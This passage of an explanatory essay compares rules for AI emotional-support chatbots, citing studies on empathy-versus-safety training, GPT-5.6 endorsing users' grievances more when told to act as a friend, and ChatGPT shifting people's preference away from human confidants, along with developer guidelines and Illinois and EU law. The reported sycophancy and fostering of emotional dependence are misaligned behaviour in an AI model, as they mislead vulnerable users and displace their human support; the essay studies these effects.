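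The version trained on empathy alone won 93.6 per cent of its comparisons on empathy but only 47.8 per cent on safety. The other version won 77.6 per cent on empathy and 62.6 per cent on safety. A developer who followed only the patients' first choice would therefore gain 16 points on empathy and lose about 15 on safety. These are win rates against other models, so the 47.8 per cent doesn't mean that half the answers were dangerous. The patients were simulated, and nobody received treatment.

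When the researchers added four more goals, including trust and patient autonomy, the safety advantage over the untrained model became too small to be statistically significant. Licensed clinicians who didn't know which model wrote each answer still preferred this version to the untrained one, but they agreed with one another only slightly better than chance on which answer was better overall. A company can't simply train a chatbot to be a good therapist when therapists disagree so much about what a good answer is.

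### Do general chatbots question people or agree with them?

Chi and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model that wasn't built for therapy, on 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. They collected three replies to each post, one with no special instructions, one with the model told to answer as the writer's close friend, and one with it told to answer as a licensed therapist. Two other AI models scored the replies for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way of seeing the situation), and endorsing (agreeing with the person's account of who or what is to blame).

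If Tom wrote that his supervisor gives him the hard jobs to humiliate him, a reply could soothe him by saying that this sounds exhausting, reframe the situation by asking whether the supervisor trusts him, or endorse his view by agreeing that the supervisor is a bully.

Different forms of reframing appeared in 68 to 85 per cent of the model's replies, while forms of endorsement appeared in 19 to 40 per cent. This is better than the common picture of chatbots as flatterers. The model was more soothing when instructed to act as a friend or a therapist than when given no instructions. As a therapist it also reframed more and endorsed less, while as a friend it reframed less and endorsed more. These changes were mostly small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation or less, but the friend agreed with people's explanations of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did.

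Endorsement isn't always a fault. A man whose supervisor really is a bully needs someone to agree with him, and a chatbot that kept suggesting kinder interpretations might help keep him in the job. Chi and colleagues accept this. They didn't measure how replies affected the people who got them, and they looked only at first replies, whereas someone who vents every evening would get hundreds.

They asked 94 American adults to rate such replies, and by majority vote these raters detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both identified. They also rated the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. The trained raters often disagreed about endorsement too, so it isn't easy for anyone to spot. Still, a company that relies on ordinary users' ratings might not notice if its chatbot stopped questioning people, so the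 endorsement rule's weakness can appear on a small scale without an electrode.

### Do people come to prefer the machine?

People can enjoy talking to a chatbot even as it changes whom they turn to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute conversation. People who chose the AI and got it rated the conversation best. Those who chose a human but got the AI didn't generally rate their conversation better than people who talked to a human rated theirs.

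Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI in future, regardless of their initial preference. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those assigned to the AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those assigned to a human.

The researchers then worked with OpenAI on a study of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some had to discuss personal topics, some had to discuss impersonal ones, and some could discuss whatever they liked. Among those given personal topics, the share who would discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent, and the share who would discuss them with a human fell from 82.6 to 72.3 per cent. Neither figure changed much among those given impersonal topics.

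The group with impersonal topics shows roughly where people's preferences would have gone without the intimate conversations, so this result is about as clear a breach of the no-shift rule as an experiment could find. The shift wasn't obviously harmful. People could choose both an AI and a human, and most still chose a human after a month of personal conversations. In the shorter experiments, talking to a stranger also made people more willing to talk to a stranger, so some of the effect may just be that people return to what they have tried. Similarly, a good therapist makes patients who had never confided in anyone more willing to do so.

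Unlike therapy, which usually ends, a chatbot is always available. Shi and colleagues found that the more often ChatGPT expressed empathy, the less likely people were to say they would choose a human afterwards, though people who were already drawing closer to it may have invited more empathy. The study did not measure what people actually did, which they suggest longer studies should follow. They also suggest that an AI could encourage people to contact others when a conversation turns emotional. The no-shift rule would require much more, and would probably forbid these conversations.

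### The developers' own rules

The constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 applies a version of the endorsement rule to reliance: Claude may let people depend on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. It can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn how. It can also give emotional support, but it should show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Asking what people would endorse on reflection is better than asking whether they are pleased, because a lonely man may enjoy flattery every evening and still not want to become someone who needs it. But the AI has to guess what he would think on reflection, and its guess may be self-serving.

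Anthropic's guidance on manipulation comes closer to the reasons rule. Under it, Claude should influence beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. This is looser than the strict reasons rule, which helps because a therapist who reminds Ruth how much she misses her sister is appealing to emotion. Anthropic's honesty requirement covers part of the truth rule.

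OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as revised in October 2025, tells its models not to flatter users or agree with them all the time. Its section on respecting people's ties to the real world also discourages the models from fostering isolation or emotional dependence. This resembles a no-shift rule for the kind of preference that Shi and colleagues measured. When users show signs of delusions or mania, the models should acknowledge their feelings without reinforcing mistaken beliefs. For example, if a manic man is sure he has solved physics, a model should sympathize with his excitement without praising his theory.

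Neither company has anything like the route rule or the illness rule, so neither company's rules need to forbid much therapy. Their models can explain antidepressants to a depressed woman and suggest the "three good things" exercise to Ruth's sister, who isn't ill.

The weakness of these rules is that models may not follow them. OpenAI's rule against constant agreement was in place when Chi and colleagues found that a single sentence telling the model to be a close friend made it agree more and question less. Any company that builds a companion app on the model can add that sentence. Its users would probably be as satisfied as before and might never find out about it.

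### How much does each approach give up?

Almost any therapy that a competent clinician would want to offer remains lawful under the European ban, including some that the stricter rules would forbid. The tradeoff is that the ban gives little protection to people whom an AI has made content without making them ill or poor.

Patients in Illinois lose access to the supervised chatbot, which has the best evidence behind it. This is a serious loss, especially for people who can't afford a weekly therapist or would wait months for one. In return, they are assured that anyone selling therapy has a licence that can be taken away. That assurance is valuable because ordinary people are poor at detecting a chatbot that only agrees with them. But the state could have kept most of this benefit by letting licensed therapists use such a tool with a patient's consent, provided they read the conversations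 and took responsibility for the results.

As written, the developers' rules give up the least, because they let a model adapt to each person. Ruth can get help on the train, and the same model can suggest that she ring her sister from the platform. But she has to trust that the company trained the model to do this and that the next version will do it too, even if people who ring their sisters spend less time with the app.
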